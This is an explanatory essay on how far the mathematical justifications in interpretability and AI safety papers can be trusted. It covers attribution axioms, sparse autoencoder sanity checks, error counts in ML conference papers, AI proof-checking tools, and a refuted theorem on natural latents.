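# How reliable are the mathematical arguments in interpretability and AI safety research?

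## What mathematical arguments do in interpretability, and five ways they fail

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a trained neural network computes and how. A neural network is a long calculation whose constants are set by an automatic training process rather than by a programmer. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, that engineers design this process but almost never understand the mechanisms it produces. Researchers want to understand them to predict what a model will do in untested situations and to catch dangerous behaviour early.

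Many interpretability papers rely on mathematics, as do many AI safety papers that forecast how AI systems will behave. In both fields, a mathematical justification is a theorem, a derivation or a set of axioms that a paper gives as a reason to trust a method or believe a claim about an AI system. Some of these justifications are wrong, and others are correct but do not support the claim.

### Activations, attributions and dictionaries

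Most interpretability work starts from activations. An activation is the list of numbers that a layer of a network produces for a given input. If a layer has two units, one that adds its two inputs and one that subtracts the second from the first, its activation for the inputs 5 and 1 is (6, 4). Real activations are longer. A layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, produces 2,304 numbers for every word or word fragment, and none of them is labeled.

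An attribution method divides a model's output among its input features, such as the pixels of an image or the words of a sentence. The obvious way to do this is to use slopes, which measure how much the output changes when a feature changes slightly. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a tiny network on which slopes mislead. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as its only input, x, goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 for larger x. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so x gets no credit for the output, although no other input could have contributed to it. The paper therefore proposes an axiom that every acceptable method must satisfy. If an input differs from a neutral baseline in only one feature, and the output differs too, that feature must receive a non-zero share.

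A sparse autoencoder works on the activations themselves. Single units tend to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers look for better building blocks, and they train a second, small network to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Suppose the dictionary holds (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 2). The activation (6, 4) equals 6 times (1, 0) plus 4 times (0, 1), but it also equals 2 times (3, 2), and training favours the shorter recipe. In general the autoencoder approximates an activation x by

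x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

where the d's are dictionary items and most of the coefficients z are zero. The standard training procedure minimises the squared error of this approximation plus a penalty, λ(|z₁| + … + |zₘ|), which pushes coefficients towards zero. For one layer of Gemma-2-2B, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used dictionaries of 73,728 items. The hope behind the method is that the items line up with concepts the model really uses, one for legal terms, say, and another for DNA sequences.

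### The missing answer key

Neither tool comes with known correct answers to check its output against. Those answers would have to describe the model rather than the world. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) defines a correct explanation as one that gives the features that actually influence the prediction, even when the model relies on a coincidence. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish by the fingers of the people holding them. "Fingers" is the right explanation for such a model, but someone who sees a method highlight the fingers cannot tell whether the model really uses them or the method is faulty.

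Sundararajan and colleagues say they turned to axioms because they found no empirical test that could separate a bad attribution method from a misbehaving model or from damage to the data. A common test alters the pixels that a method ranks highest and measures how far the model's score drops. But the score may drop only because the altered picture is unlike anything in the training data. Agreement between methods can't replace such a test either. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

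Researchers can check a method against known answers when they build the network or data by hand. Korznikov and colleagues made artificial activations out of 3,200 known directions and trained four kinds of sparse autoencoder on them. In the more realistic of their two set-ups, all four accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data, which would normally pass as a good result. But three of the four had found only 7–9% of the true directions, and the best had found 43%. Researchers can't measure this share on a real model because they don't know its true directions.

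A theorem seems to offer a way round the problem, because a method that satisfies an axiom does so on every benchmark, as Sarpong and Commey point out. Sometimes a proof, called a uniqueness theorem, shows that only one method satisfies a given set of axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) describes this possibility in general terms. Anyone who accepts the axioms must then accept the method, but people can still disagree about the axioms. Sarpong and Commey accept this, and hold that asking which of two explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

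### Three links between a theorem and a claim

A mathematical justification has three links, and any one of them can fail even if the other two are sound. Suppose a paper proves that an attribution method satisfies completeness, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on the baseline. Suppose its abstract also claims that the method shows doctors why a network flagged a scan.

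The first link is the proof that leads from the assumptions to the conclusion. Conferences and journals ask about it directly. For example, a checklist item reproduced in *Measure Less, Know More* (2026) calls for the full set of assumptions and "a complete (and correct) proof" for each theoretical result. A program called a proof assistant can check every step of a proof once the statement and proof have been rewritten in a formal language, a process called formalization. *The Lean Theorem Prover*, by de Moura, Kong and colleagues, describes Lean, a widely used proof assistant, as having a small trusted kernel, meaning that the final check rests on a short piece of code. Formalization can expose missing assumptions in statements most people would accept, such as (a − b) + b = a. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 gives 0, adding 3 gives 3, and the statement cannot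 be proved without the assumption that b is no larger than a. Lean cannot check whether the formal statement describes the right thing.

An argument can also fail because its assumptions don't match the real network. The usual proof of completeness assumes that the output varies smoothly enough for calculus, which has to be checked for a network full of kinks. The match is less certain for the four working assumptions of interpretability research that *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists: that concepts correspond to directions among the activations, that mechanisms sit in particular parts of the network, that each mechanism is relevant to only a few inputs, and that complex computations consist of simpler ones. When these hold is an open question, and so is the formal definition of a "feature", which is the subject of many of the theorems.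 Many papers can also depend on the same assumption. *Position* (2025), which calls for a conference track devoted to refutations, gives the example of "model collapse", where many papers relied on one critical assumption to conclude that future generative models were doomed.

The third link is the step from the conclusion to the claim in the abstract, and the imaginary paper about scans fails here. A method that assigns the entire difference to the top-left pixel, and nothing to the others, also satisfies completeness for every scan and every network. So even if the proof is correct and the network meets every assumption, the doctor still has no reason to believe the picture. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the same gap in experimental work, where researchers show that they can read a concept from a network's activations and report this as evidence that the network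 computes that concept.

Complaints about using mathematics to impress predate most of this literature. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) borrowed the economist Paul Romer's word "mathiness" for papers that mix formal and informal claims, so that vague definitions hide problems in the theory and technical depth covers for weak prose. They singled out "spurious theorems", which lend authority to an experimental result without supporting it. One example was the paper that introduced Adam, a popular training algorithm. The paper was about non-convex problems, but its convergence theorem was for convex ones, and other researchers later found the proof to be wrong. Steinhardt cited one of his own papers as another example, and Lipton recalled an experienced postdoc telling him, early in his doctorate, that his draft needed more equations to get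 past reviewers. They wrote to start a debate and gave examples without estimating how common the problem was. In 2026, Simon and colleagues still warn newcomers that conferences tend to reward technical complexity over simplicity.

### Five failures

"Mathiness" is a charge about style and motive. For judging a particular theorem it is more useful to know which link broke, and how.

The simplest failure is an invalid step, where the conclusion does not follow. Suppose someone proves that neuron A carries no information about the output, proves the same for neuron B, and concludes that the pair carries none. If A and B are independent fair coin flips and the output is 1 exactly when they differ, neither neuron alone carries any information about the output, but together they determine it. A single counterexample like this, which meets the assumptions but violates the conclusion, is enough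 to show that the step is invalid.

In other theorems, an assumption is missing or too weak, and the conclusion follows once that assumption is added or strengthened. For example, "This layer multiplies its input by a matrix, so different inputs give different activations" is true if the matrix is invertible. Assuming only that the matrix is not zero is too weak, since a matrix that keeps the first number and replaces the second with zero sends both (1, 2) and (1, 3) to (1, 0). There is no sharp distinction between a missing assumption and a false step, because any false theorem becomes true under enough assumptions. The value of a repair depends on whether real networks meet the new assumption and whether anyone can test that they do.

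An argument can also fail because it applies a theorem outside the setting where it was proved. For example, a decreasing sequence of positive whole numbers must end. The training loss, which measures a network's error, is also positive, but even if it falls at every step, training need not end, because the loss need not be a whole number and 1, ½, ¼, … goes on for ever. The theorem is correct in its original setting, but its proof relies on a property that everything in that setting has. People working there had no need to mention the property, so someone who borrows the theorem may not notice that it is missing.

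A conclusion can also be true but hold in almost every case, so observing it is not evidence of any particular structure. For example, a linear rule fitted to 768 activations per sentence will almost always sort 500 sentences perfectly into two groups, however the groups were chosen. The score is perfect because the rule has more coefficients than there are sentences, and it would be perfect even for a network that had learned nothing. The remedy is to compare the score with a null baseline, which is the result the test gives where the claimed structure is known to be absent, such as in an untrained network.

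A good deal of experimental work has held up poorly against null baselines. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is named after a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The paper used 1,000 sentences to train simple classifiers to predict the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of BERT, an older language model, and repeated this with 100 copies of BERT that had random weights. The classifiers did much better than random guessing at every layer of the trained model, but the results at each layer were not statistically distinguishable from those for the random copies. The later layers did show a trend toward outperforming the random copies.

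Korznikov and colleagues ran a comparable test on sparse autoencoders, holding the dictionary or the encoder at or near random values. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of targeted edits to the model. One of the baselines leaves room for some learning because each dictionary direction can tilt by up to about 37 degrees, while the others freeze the dictionary or the encoder completely. Metrics can also fail this kind of test. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) found in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that many common scores for explanations of single neurons did not change after massive changes to the concept labels. A result that fails to beat its null baseline may still be true, but the experiment no longer supports it.

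The last failure is to read a theorem about an idealised object as a claim about a trained system. It is a theorem that a perfect player of noughts and crosses never loses, but this doesn't guarantee that a program that learned the game from ten thousand examples never loses, because the program is not a perfect player. Studying idealised objects is fine, as long as a paper's abstract doesn't extend the conclusion to trained systems without an argument. Simon and colleagues count solvable idealised settings among their evidence that a real theory of deep learning is emerging, and compare them with the harmonic oscillator in physics. They also want such a theory to state where it stops applying, and they observe that much classical theory used highly simplified models of data, which left a gap between its predictions and practice.

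### How the cases were chosen

Eight cases from published work illustrate these failures. They were chosen because readers can look up the original argument, the objection and what became of both. The cases show how mathematical justifications go wrong but not how often, because few papers are written just to report that a theorem was checked and found sound, and errors in unchecked theorems go unrecorded. Estimating a failure rate requires counts across whole bodies of papers, including sound ones, and only a few such counts exist.

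## How many errors published papers contain, and who finds them

The largest count of errors in AI papers comes from an automatic checker. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (*To Err Is Human*, 2025) built it from GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, and ran it on 2,500 published papers drawn at random from two large machine learning conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR). The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in all but 19 papers.

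One copy of GPT-5 read each paper and listed only "objective" mistakes, such as a wrong formula, a miscalculation or a table that contradicts the text. A second copy removed what it judged to be false alarms. It also marked some of the remaining mistakes as potentially substantive, meaning they could change a result, alter how readers interpret the findings or cause confusion that a typical reader would not easily notice.

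| Venue | Papers | Flagged mistakes per paper | Papers with a potentially substantive mistake | Change in mistakes per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 1,600 | 4.49 | 23.8% | 4.1 (2018) to 5.2 (2025) |
| NeurIPS | 500 | 4.68 | 30.8% | 3.8 (2021) to 5.9 (2025) |
| TMLR | 400 | 5.28 | 36.0% | 5.0 (2022–23) to 5.5 (2025) |

Part of the rise at NeurIPS could have come from the conference requiring appendices inside the main document only from 2024–25, which gave the checker more text to check. Bianchi and colleagues therefore repeated the count on the first ten pages of each NeurIPS paper, and it still rose. That doesn't show that authors have become more careless, because the study counts mistakes per paper rather than per formula, and authors may put more formulas on a page than they did in 2021.

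### What the flagged mistakes look like

Mistakes in mathematics and formulas made up 54.0% of the total, mistakes in the text 31.4%, mistakes in tables and figures 9.3%, and mistakes in cross-references 5.3%. The mathematical category ranges from typos in equations to invalid proofs, and the study does not count these separately, so it gives no rate of false theorems. "Substantive" mistakes also include more than false theorems. One ICLR 2018 paper gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs when the real figure was about 0.3 million, and both the checker and a human reviewer classed this as substantive.

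Some of the flagged mistakes do invalidate a theorem. A paper at ICLR 2021 described a neural network that summarizes a graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows. Each node starts with a number, and each layer computes a new number for the node from its old one and from the numbers of the nodes that point to it. The network then takes the nodes that no arrow leaves and pools their numbers from all layers into one unordered collection. According to the theorem, two different graphs never get the same summary if each component of the network is injective, meaning that it never gives the same output for two different inputs. The proof assumed that two graphs had the same summary and inferred that their nodes must have the same numbers at every layer. The checker objected that two collections can be equal even when the numbers belong to different nodes.

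A human reviewer then built a counterexample from two graphs, each with two nodes and no arrows. The nodes start at 0 and 2 in the first graph and at 1 and 3 in the second. The network has a single layer, which swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3, so it never merges two inputs. After this layer, the first graph has the numbers 1 and 3, and the second has 0 and 2. Pooling the numbers from before and after the layer gives {0, 1, 2, 3} for both graphs, so two different graphs have the same summary and the theorem is false as stated. Tagging each number with its layer would tell these two graphs apart, but that would make it a different network, which would need a new proof.

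One wrong step can also invalidate several results. An ICLR 2020 paper on control compared a rule that always picks one definite action with a rule that picks uniformly from a continuous range. Its proof relied on a finite limit to how many times more likely the first rule can be to pick an action than the second. No such limit exists, because the uniform rule gives any single action a probability of zero, including the one the first rule always picks. A reviewer concluded that the mistake invalidated three of the paper's four main theoretical results.

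Other mistakes are easy to repair. In a proof from ICLR 2024, the authors treated the size of a sum as equal to the sum of the sizes, when it can be smaller, and left out an absolute value. The checker proposed both corrections, and the reviewer agreed that they made the proof sound. Overall, the checker proposed fixes for 207 of the 240 confirmed mistakes, and human reviewers accepted 157 of those fixes.

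### Correcting the count

A raw count of flags includes false alarms and leaves out mistakes the checker missed. Bianchi and colleagues measured both. To estimate precision, the share of flags that are real mistakes, they checked 316 flags in 60 papers by hand and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. Many of the false alarms came from unusual notation or faulty text recognition, which in one paper dropped a square root from a correct formula. To estimate recall, the share of real mistakes that the checker finds, they planted 90 mistakes in copies of five papers, of which the checker found 60.0%.

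With these two figures one can correct the average:

4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60 ≈ 6.5 mistakes per paper

Removing the false alarms leaves about 3.9 real mistakes per paper. If these are 60% of all mistakes, the total is about 6.5. The same calculation for mathematical mistakes alone, where recall was 66.7%, gives about 3 per paper, including typos. That figure assumes that the checker is right about mathematics as often as about everything else.

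Both corrections are rough. All 60 papers in the precision test had at least one flag that the checker had marked as substantive, compared with only about 27% of the full sample. They also had more flags than usual, averaging 5.3 per paper. The checker may be right more or less often in the remaining papers, but nobody has measured this. The study's own authors judged the flags.

The recall figure has a different weakness because it was measured on planted errors. Natural errors may be harder to spot, since the authors and several reviewers have already missed them. If they are, the checker finds fewer than 60% of them and the true number is above 6.5.

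The estimated share of papers with a substantive mistake is even harder to correct, because people disagree about what is substantive. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the checker marked 76 as substantive and the human reviewers marked 86, but they agreed on only 62. The reviewers also disagreed among themselves. Bianchi and colleagues advise caution about these counts but consider the upward trend robust.

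### What reviewers have to check

All of these papers had passed peer review. On the 2026 review form for ICML, one of the three large machine learning conferences, reviewers assess whether proofs are correct and rest on reasonable assumptions. According to the instructions, judging a paper's claims may involve verifying proofs, and such checking often takes longer than any other part of the review. At NeurIPS, correctness is the primary criterion for theory papers. Reviewers there "are not expected to verify every line", but they should examine the core arguments closely enough to be highly confident in the results.

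Authors often put long proofs in an appendix. The faulty proof about graphs, for example, was on page 13, in Appendix A. In an FAQ for one of its 2026 tracks, NeurIPS tells reviewers that they are welcome to read supplementary material but don't have to. Under that rule, a conference can publish a proof that none of its reviewers has read, even if they all did what was required of them.

It is not known how often reviewers check proofs. ICML's review form suggests that the conference does not expect every reviewer to do so. Reviewers rate their confidence in their assessment from 1 to 5, and the descriptions of scores 1, 2 and 3 all include "Math/other details were not carefully checked." Only the description of score 5 mentions a careful check, and the description of score 4 does not specify either way. A reviewer can therefore be "fairly confident" about a paper, which is a 3, without having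 carefully checked its mathematics. ICML publishes the reviews of accepted papers, and if these include the confidence scores, someone could count how many reviewers claim to have checked, though the count would rely on self-reports.

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) cites controlled studies in which expert reviewers overlooked major errors and recommended flawed papers for acceptance. The reviewing workload has also grown. Bianchi and colleagues report that ICLR submissions rose from 1,013 in 2018 to 19,619 in 2026.

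Errors that reviewers miss are found when authors post corrected versions, readers leave comments, or, occasionally, someone rewrites a proof for a proof assistant and finds that a step doesn't follow. None of this is systematic, which is one reason for the interest in AI checkers.

### How much AI checkers find

Xi and colleagues tested whether five language models could find errors that would break a paper's central claims. They took papers accepted at ICML in 2025 and had a model list each paper's claims, then rewrite a passage so that one claim no longer held. They threw out errors that were too easy, including every error that a fresh copy of the same model could find. This removed 93% of the errors GPT-5 had written. The final benchmark has 713 test cases, each a paper with one planted error. Some papers appear twice, once with an error from GPT-5 and once with one from Google's Gemini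 2.5 Pro.

GPT-5 did best. It named the planted error 39.1% of the time when it could list up to ten suspicious passages per paper, and 9.0% of the time when it could list only one. These figures are low partly because Xi and colleagues kept only errors that a strong model had already missed. They also cover errors of every kind, not just mathematical ones. Bianchi and colleagues had measured 60% recall with a checker built on the same model, which shows how much recall depends on the errors in the test. Using 39.1% in the correction above would give about 10 mistakes per paper instead of 6.5.

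A more recent test uses errors that nobody planted. The K2 Team (2026), in *K2-Horizon*, a report on a family of open language models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, collected 200 mathematics preprints, mostly about numerical methods. They relied mainly on corrections that the authors had made in later versions, and from these they compiled a list of 717 issues in the earlier versions. They then graded each issue by the repair it needs:

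- A minor issue has a short, routine repair that leaves every substantive claim as strong as before.
- A moderate issue needs a new argument of limited size, or a limited weakening of the claim.
- A serious issue needs an essentially new proof or a major loss of mathematical content, or has no known repair.

Only 47 of the 717 issues were serious, which is encouraging, but the collection includes only preprints whose authors found something to correct. It leaves out errors that nobody has noticed, and it may leave out papers that authors withdrew because they could not repair the main theorem.

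The K2 Team gave the preprints to eleven language models and recorded which issues each one found.

| Kind of issue | Number | Share found by the average model |
|---|---|---|
| Broken proof step | 210 | 53% |
| Missing or violated premise | 173 | 44% |
| Theorem that claims more than its proof shows | 93 | 55% |
| Text that claims more than the mathematics shows | 131 | 35% |
| Faulty algorithm | 75 | 36% |
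| Other false statement | 35 | 32% |

These kinds of issue correspond fairly well to the links between a theorem and a claim. Broken steps occur in the proof, missing premises in the assumptions, and overclaims in the text in the final step from the theorem to what the paper says about it. One preprint, for example, claimed that an algorithm would converge at an ever-increasing rate as the user shrank a certain parameter, but proved only a steady rate for each fixed value of the parameter. Every formula in such a paper can be correct, in which case a proof assistant would find no error. On average, a model found only about a third of these overclaims, and all eleven models missed 21 of the 131. All eleven also missed one serious issue, which was also a claim in the text.

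The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, did far better than the average, finding 77.4% of all issues and 45 of the 47 serious ones. The next best, GPT-5.6 Sol, found 54.1% of all issues and 39 of the serious ones. GPT-6 Astra was less reliable at reviewing whole papers. It found every listed issue in 92 of the 200 preprints, but described and graded every issue correctly in only 24 of those 92.

The benchmark measures recall but not false alarms, and its scoring did not penalise extra reports. GPT-6 Astra reported about 15 issues per preprint, while the other models reported between 2 and 7. Fewer than 3 of Astra's 15 matched an issue on the list. The other 12 or so could be real mistakes that the authors never corrected, false alarms, or a mixture. The difference matters to a referee, who has to read all 15.

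### Checkers at the 2026 conferences

Several conferences have nonetheless started to use such tools, mostly to help authors before they submit. The most widespread is Google's Paper Assistant Tool, which runs on the company's Gemini models. Its first trial was at STOC 2026, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Woodruff told authors in *An Experimental Program for AI-Powered Feedback at STOC* that the trial was optional and that the program committee would not see the output. Google Research's *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* reports that the tool found calculation and logic errors.

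ICML followed in January 2026 with a much larger trial, which ended two days before the full-paper deadline. *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, by Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues, reports that the tool gave feedback on about 4,500 papers, usually within half an hour. In a survey afterwards, 35.4% of authors whose papers contained theory said the tool had found significant gaps in the theory that took more than an hour to fix. Among authors with experimental results, 31% said the feedback had led them to run new experiments.

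If that first figure is representative, about a third of theory papers still had a significant gap shortly before submission. But it comes from 869 survey replies, and authors who found the tool useful may have been more likely to reply. Respondents also decided for themselves what counted as a significant gap. Google researchers and the conference's program chairs ran the trial together and also wrote the retrospective. It doesn't compare papers that went through the tool with papers that didn't, so we can't estimate from it how many errors the tool kept out of print.

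NeurIPS (2026) and ICLR have since offered the tool to their authors. Xi and colleagues mention that AAAI, another large AI conference, added reviews written by language models to the human reviews for its 2026 meeting. NeurIPS is running an experiment in 2026 on how reviewers use language models and how this affects their reviews.

*When LLM Review Cryptography Papers* (Mohnblatt, 2026) describes how a Gemini model, told to act as a hostile reviewer, found a bug that human readers had missed in a cryptography paper by Guan and Yogev. One such success is little evidence of how often the method fails, which is why the benchmarks are needed.

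### Interpretability papers

The closest thing to an error count for interpretability is *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026), which instead audits whether papers state the assumptions behind their causal claims. Interpretability papers often claim that a certain part of a network is responsible for a certain behaviour. To support this, researchers may use activation patching, in which they run the model on one input, replace some of its activations with those from another input, and see whether the output changes. If it does, they conclude that the replaced part normally drives the behaviour.

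That conclusion assumes, among other things, that the replacement does not activate a second pathway that is normally inactive. Lin and Liu cite 2024 work by Makelov, Lange, Geiger and Nanda, who showed that this kind of patching can create an illusion. A patch along what looks like the right direction among the activations can change the output as expected, even though the behaviour may not normally depend on that direction. Lin and Liu call such conditions identification assumptions, a term from econometrics, where researchers customarily state them when making causal claims.

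Lin and Liu first examined ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders and related methods. None had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed some of the assumptions in passing, and four stated none. Five of the ten treated a good score on a validation test, such as a large effect from patching, as if it established the cause, and another three did so in part. Lin and Liu then extended the audit to 30 papers, with two people classifying each one independently, and again found no such section.

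The finding of zero out of ten is the stronger of the two results because it came from a search of the papers' main text. But Lin and Liu chose the ten papers by hand, and one person did all the classifying. Even a random sample of ten would leave a lot of uncertainty. If a quarter of all interpretability papers had such a section, a random sample of ten would include none about 6% of the time.

The count of zero out of 30 adds almost no evidence about whether papers include a section on their assumptions, because the two coders used only titles, abstracts and details such as the year and venue. Abstracts rarely mention such a section, so the coders would probably have recorded zero even if all 30 papers had one. Lin and Liu acknowledge this limit and defend the method as a check of what readers see first. But they also describe the zero as a robust finding about whether papers contain such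 sections, which abstracts cannot show.

Agreement between the coders was weak on the key item, which was how far a paper discloses its assumptions. They gave the same answer for 57% of the papers. Some agreement would occur by luck, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The coders' kappa was 0.26, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Working backwards, chance alone would have produced agreement on about 42% of the papers, so the coders got only a quarter of the way from there to full agreement. When another person reclassified the 30 papers, agreement with the earlier labels on this item had a kappa of just 0.08. Lin and Liu take the disagreement as further evidence that papers state their assumptions unclearly. They may be right, but vague coding rules or abstracts with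 too little information would produce the same numbers.

The count of papers that treat a validation score as proof of a cause also varies, from 19 of 30 if disagreements are settled in the papers' favour to 26 of 30 if they are settled against them. Lin and Liu say that neither audit estimates how common the problem is, and that their case for disclosure doesn't depend on the numbers.

A paper can state its assumptions in a footnote, or leave them out and still be right, so the lack of an assumptions section is not an error. Leaving them out does make it harder for readers to check whether the conclusion follows.

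None of these studies gives an error rate for interpretability or AI safety papers. Bianchi and colleagues break their results down by venue, year and type of mistake, but not by topic. Their averages may not apply to interpretability, since some influential work in the field never goes through a conference or journal. Two of the ten papers in Lin and Liu's first audit appeared in an online series run by the AI company Anthropic. The checker that Bianchi and colleagues built costs under 50 cents per paper, so running it on a few hundred interpretability papers would be cheap. Most of the cost would be for experts to confirm the errors it flags. Those experts would also have to look for overclaims in the text themselves, because the checkers miss many of them.

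## A false theorem about natural latents and its repair

Some theory that bears on interpretability appears on LessWrong, a discussion site where readers' comments take the place of peer review. In August 2025, *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) presented a theorem there with a full proof. About eight weeks later, two readers showed that the theorem was false. It was a step in a larger project on natural latents, an attempt to work out when one mind's concepts can be reliably translated into another's.

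Two models can make identical predictions using different internal variables. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to what they both observe but explain it with different hidden variables, called latents. They ask when Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses. Alice could be a person whose latent is a human concept, and Bob could be a neural network. If her concept meets the conditions for certainty, and the network's own variables explain the same observations, then the network contains the concept in some form and researchers can hope to read it out. The theory doesn't specify where in the network the concept is.

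### Mediation and redundancy

Suppose a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10%. Someone draws a coin at random and flips it twice. Call the flips X₁ and X₂, and let the latent Λ be the coin that was drawn.

Λ satisfies mediation if X₁ and X₂ are independent once Λ is known. It does here, because someone who knows which coin it is learns nothing about the second flip from the first. Λ satisfies redundancy if either observation alone gives as much information about Λ as both together. Single flips fail this condition. After one head, the chance that the coin is the heads-heavy one is 90%, and after two heads it is almost 99%, so the second flip adds information. If X₁ and X₂ are batches of a hundred flips, either batch identifies the coin almost with certainty, and the other adds almost no information. A latent that satisfies both conditions is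 a natural latent.

Real variables meet these conditions only approximately, so the theory needs a measure of how far off they are. Wentworth and Lorell chose the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the true distribution P and the distribution Q that would hold if the condition were exact:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

The divergence is zero only when P and Q are the same. In the coin example, two single flips come out as two heads with probability 0.41, two tails with probability 0.41, and each mixed result with probability 0.09. If we ignore the coin and treat the flips as independent, each result has probability 0.25. The divergence is then 0.82 × ln(0.41/0.25) + 0.18 × ln(0.09/0.25) ≈ 0.22 nats, or 0.32 bits. This is the mediation error of a blank latent, which always has the same value.

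The central theorem of *Natural Latents* is that any latent satisfying mediation determines any latent satisfying redundancy. Any information X₁ and X₂ share must pass through the mediator, so the mediator contains it. Wentworth and Lorell apply the theorem to a coin of unknown bias and two batches of 1,000 flips. The majority result of the first batch can be recovered from the second with an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits. By the theorem, anyone who knows the coin's bias can recover that result with an average uncertainty of at most about 0.12 bits.

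If Alice's latent is natural, it is therefore a function of any mediator Bob might use. The converse has a short proof. X₁ and X₂ each trivially mediate between X₁ and X₂, so Bob could use either as his latent. Alice's latent must then be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

### A weaker kind of redundancy

In that paper, redundancy means that each observation alone determines the latent, at least approximately, and such a latent is called deterministic. A stochastic natural latent only has to meet the weaker condition in the coin example, that the second observation gives no information about Λ beyond what the first gives, even if Λ remains uncertain.

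Harwood illustrates the difference with 32 coins labeled from 00000 to 11111, whose chance of heads rises in equal steps from 0 to 1. Someone picks a coin and tosses it in two batches of 200. Harwood expects the full label to be an approximate stochastic natural latent. It isn't a deterministic one, because 200 tosses leave its last digits uncertain. But the first digit, which shows whether the coin favors heads, is usually clear from either batch. Dropping the uncertain digits turns a stochastic latent into a deterministic one that is nearly as good.

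Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that something like this is always possible, and in April 2025 they offered a $500 bounty for a proof. In August they closed the bounty with their own proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists". They planned for nearly all their later research on natural latents to build on this result. The proof depended on the resampling theorem.

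### The resampling theorem

To resample a latent, look only at X₂, work out how probable each value of Λ is, and draw a new value Λ′ with those probabilities. Once X₂ is known, X₁ says nothing more about Λ′, because X₁ played no part in the draw. One of the two redundancy errors is now exactly zero. The theorem was about the other one. If Λ starts with

D(P[X₁,X₂,Λ] ‖ P[X₁,X₂] P[Λ|X₂]) ≤ ε and D(P[X₁,X₂,Λ] ‖ P[X₁,X₂] P[Λ|X₁]) ≤ ε

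then, according to the theorem,

D(P[X₁,X₂,Λ′] ‖ P[X₁,X₂] P[Λ′|X₁]) ≤ 9ε

The proof by Wentworth and Lorell had three steps:

1. Replace Λ with a latent that equals Λ with some small probability and is otherwise blank. This multiplies every error by the same small factor and leaves their ratios alone. If the bound failed anywhere, it would also fail for errors as small as one likes, so it is enough to prove it for tiny errors.
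2. For tiny errors, replace the KL divergence with the first terms of its Taylor series, which give 2 Σ (√P − √Q)². This is twice a squared distance in ordinary geometry.
3. Go from one end of the desired comparison to the other in three stretches, each with an average length of at most √(ε/2). The whole route is at most 3√(ε/2) long. Squaring and doubling this gives 9ε.

### Where the approximation breaks

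Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found the fault between the first two steps and explained it in a comment on *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. The Taylor approximation is accurate when √P − √Q is small compared with √P. The first step shrinks this difference, but it also shrinks P at the same rate.

Their illustration is a variable with two values, where P(0) = zp, Q(0) = zq, and z shrinks towards zero. Taking p = 1 and q = 4 gives these numbers:

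| z | P(0) | Q(0) | √Q(0) − √P(0) | Same, divided by √P(0) | True KL divergence | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.0166 | 0.0205 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.000161 | 0.000200 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.000004 | 0.001 | 1 | 0.00000161 | 0.00000200 |

The third-order term that the proof dropped is a third of the cube of the fifth column, so it stays at 1/3 however small z becomes, and the approximation remains about 24% too high. With other values the approximation is too low, which is worse because the proof needs an upper bound. If Q(0) is a ten-thousandth of P(0), the approximation is less than a quarter of the true divergence, and the shortfall grows without limit as Q(0) approaches zero.

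The authors first replied that the flaw might not be fatal, because the dropped term is multiplied by P, which does go to zero. But the terms the proof kept go to zero just as fast, so the dropped term never becomes negligible relative to them. In their next update, the authors agreed that the approximation needs Q/P to be close to 1, which the first step does not establish.

Gillen and Harwood also had a counterexample showing that the theorem itself was false, not just its proof. It was a distribution for which the error after resampling was more than 10 times the larger of the two original errors. They then varied its parameters and found a family of distributions in which this ratio is unbounded, so replacing 9 with a bigger number would not fix the theorem.

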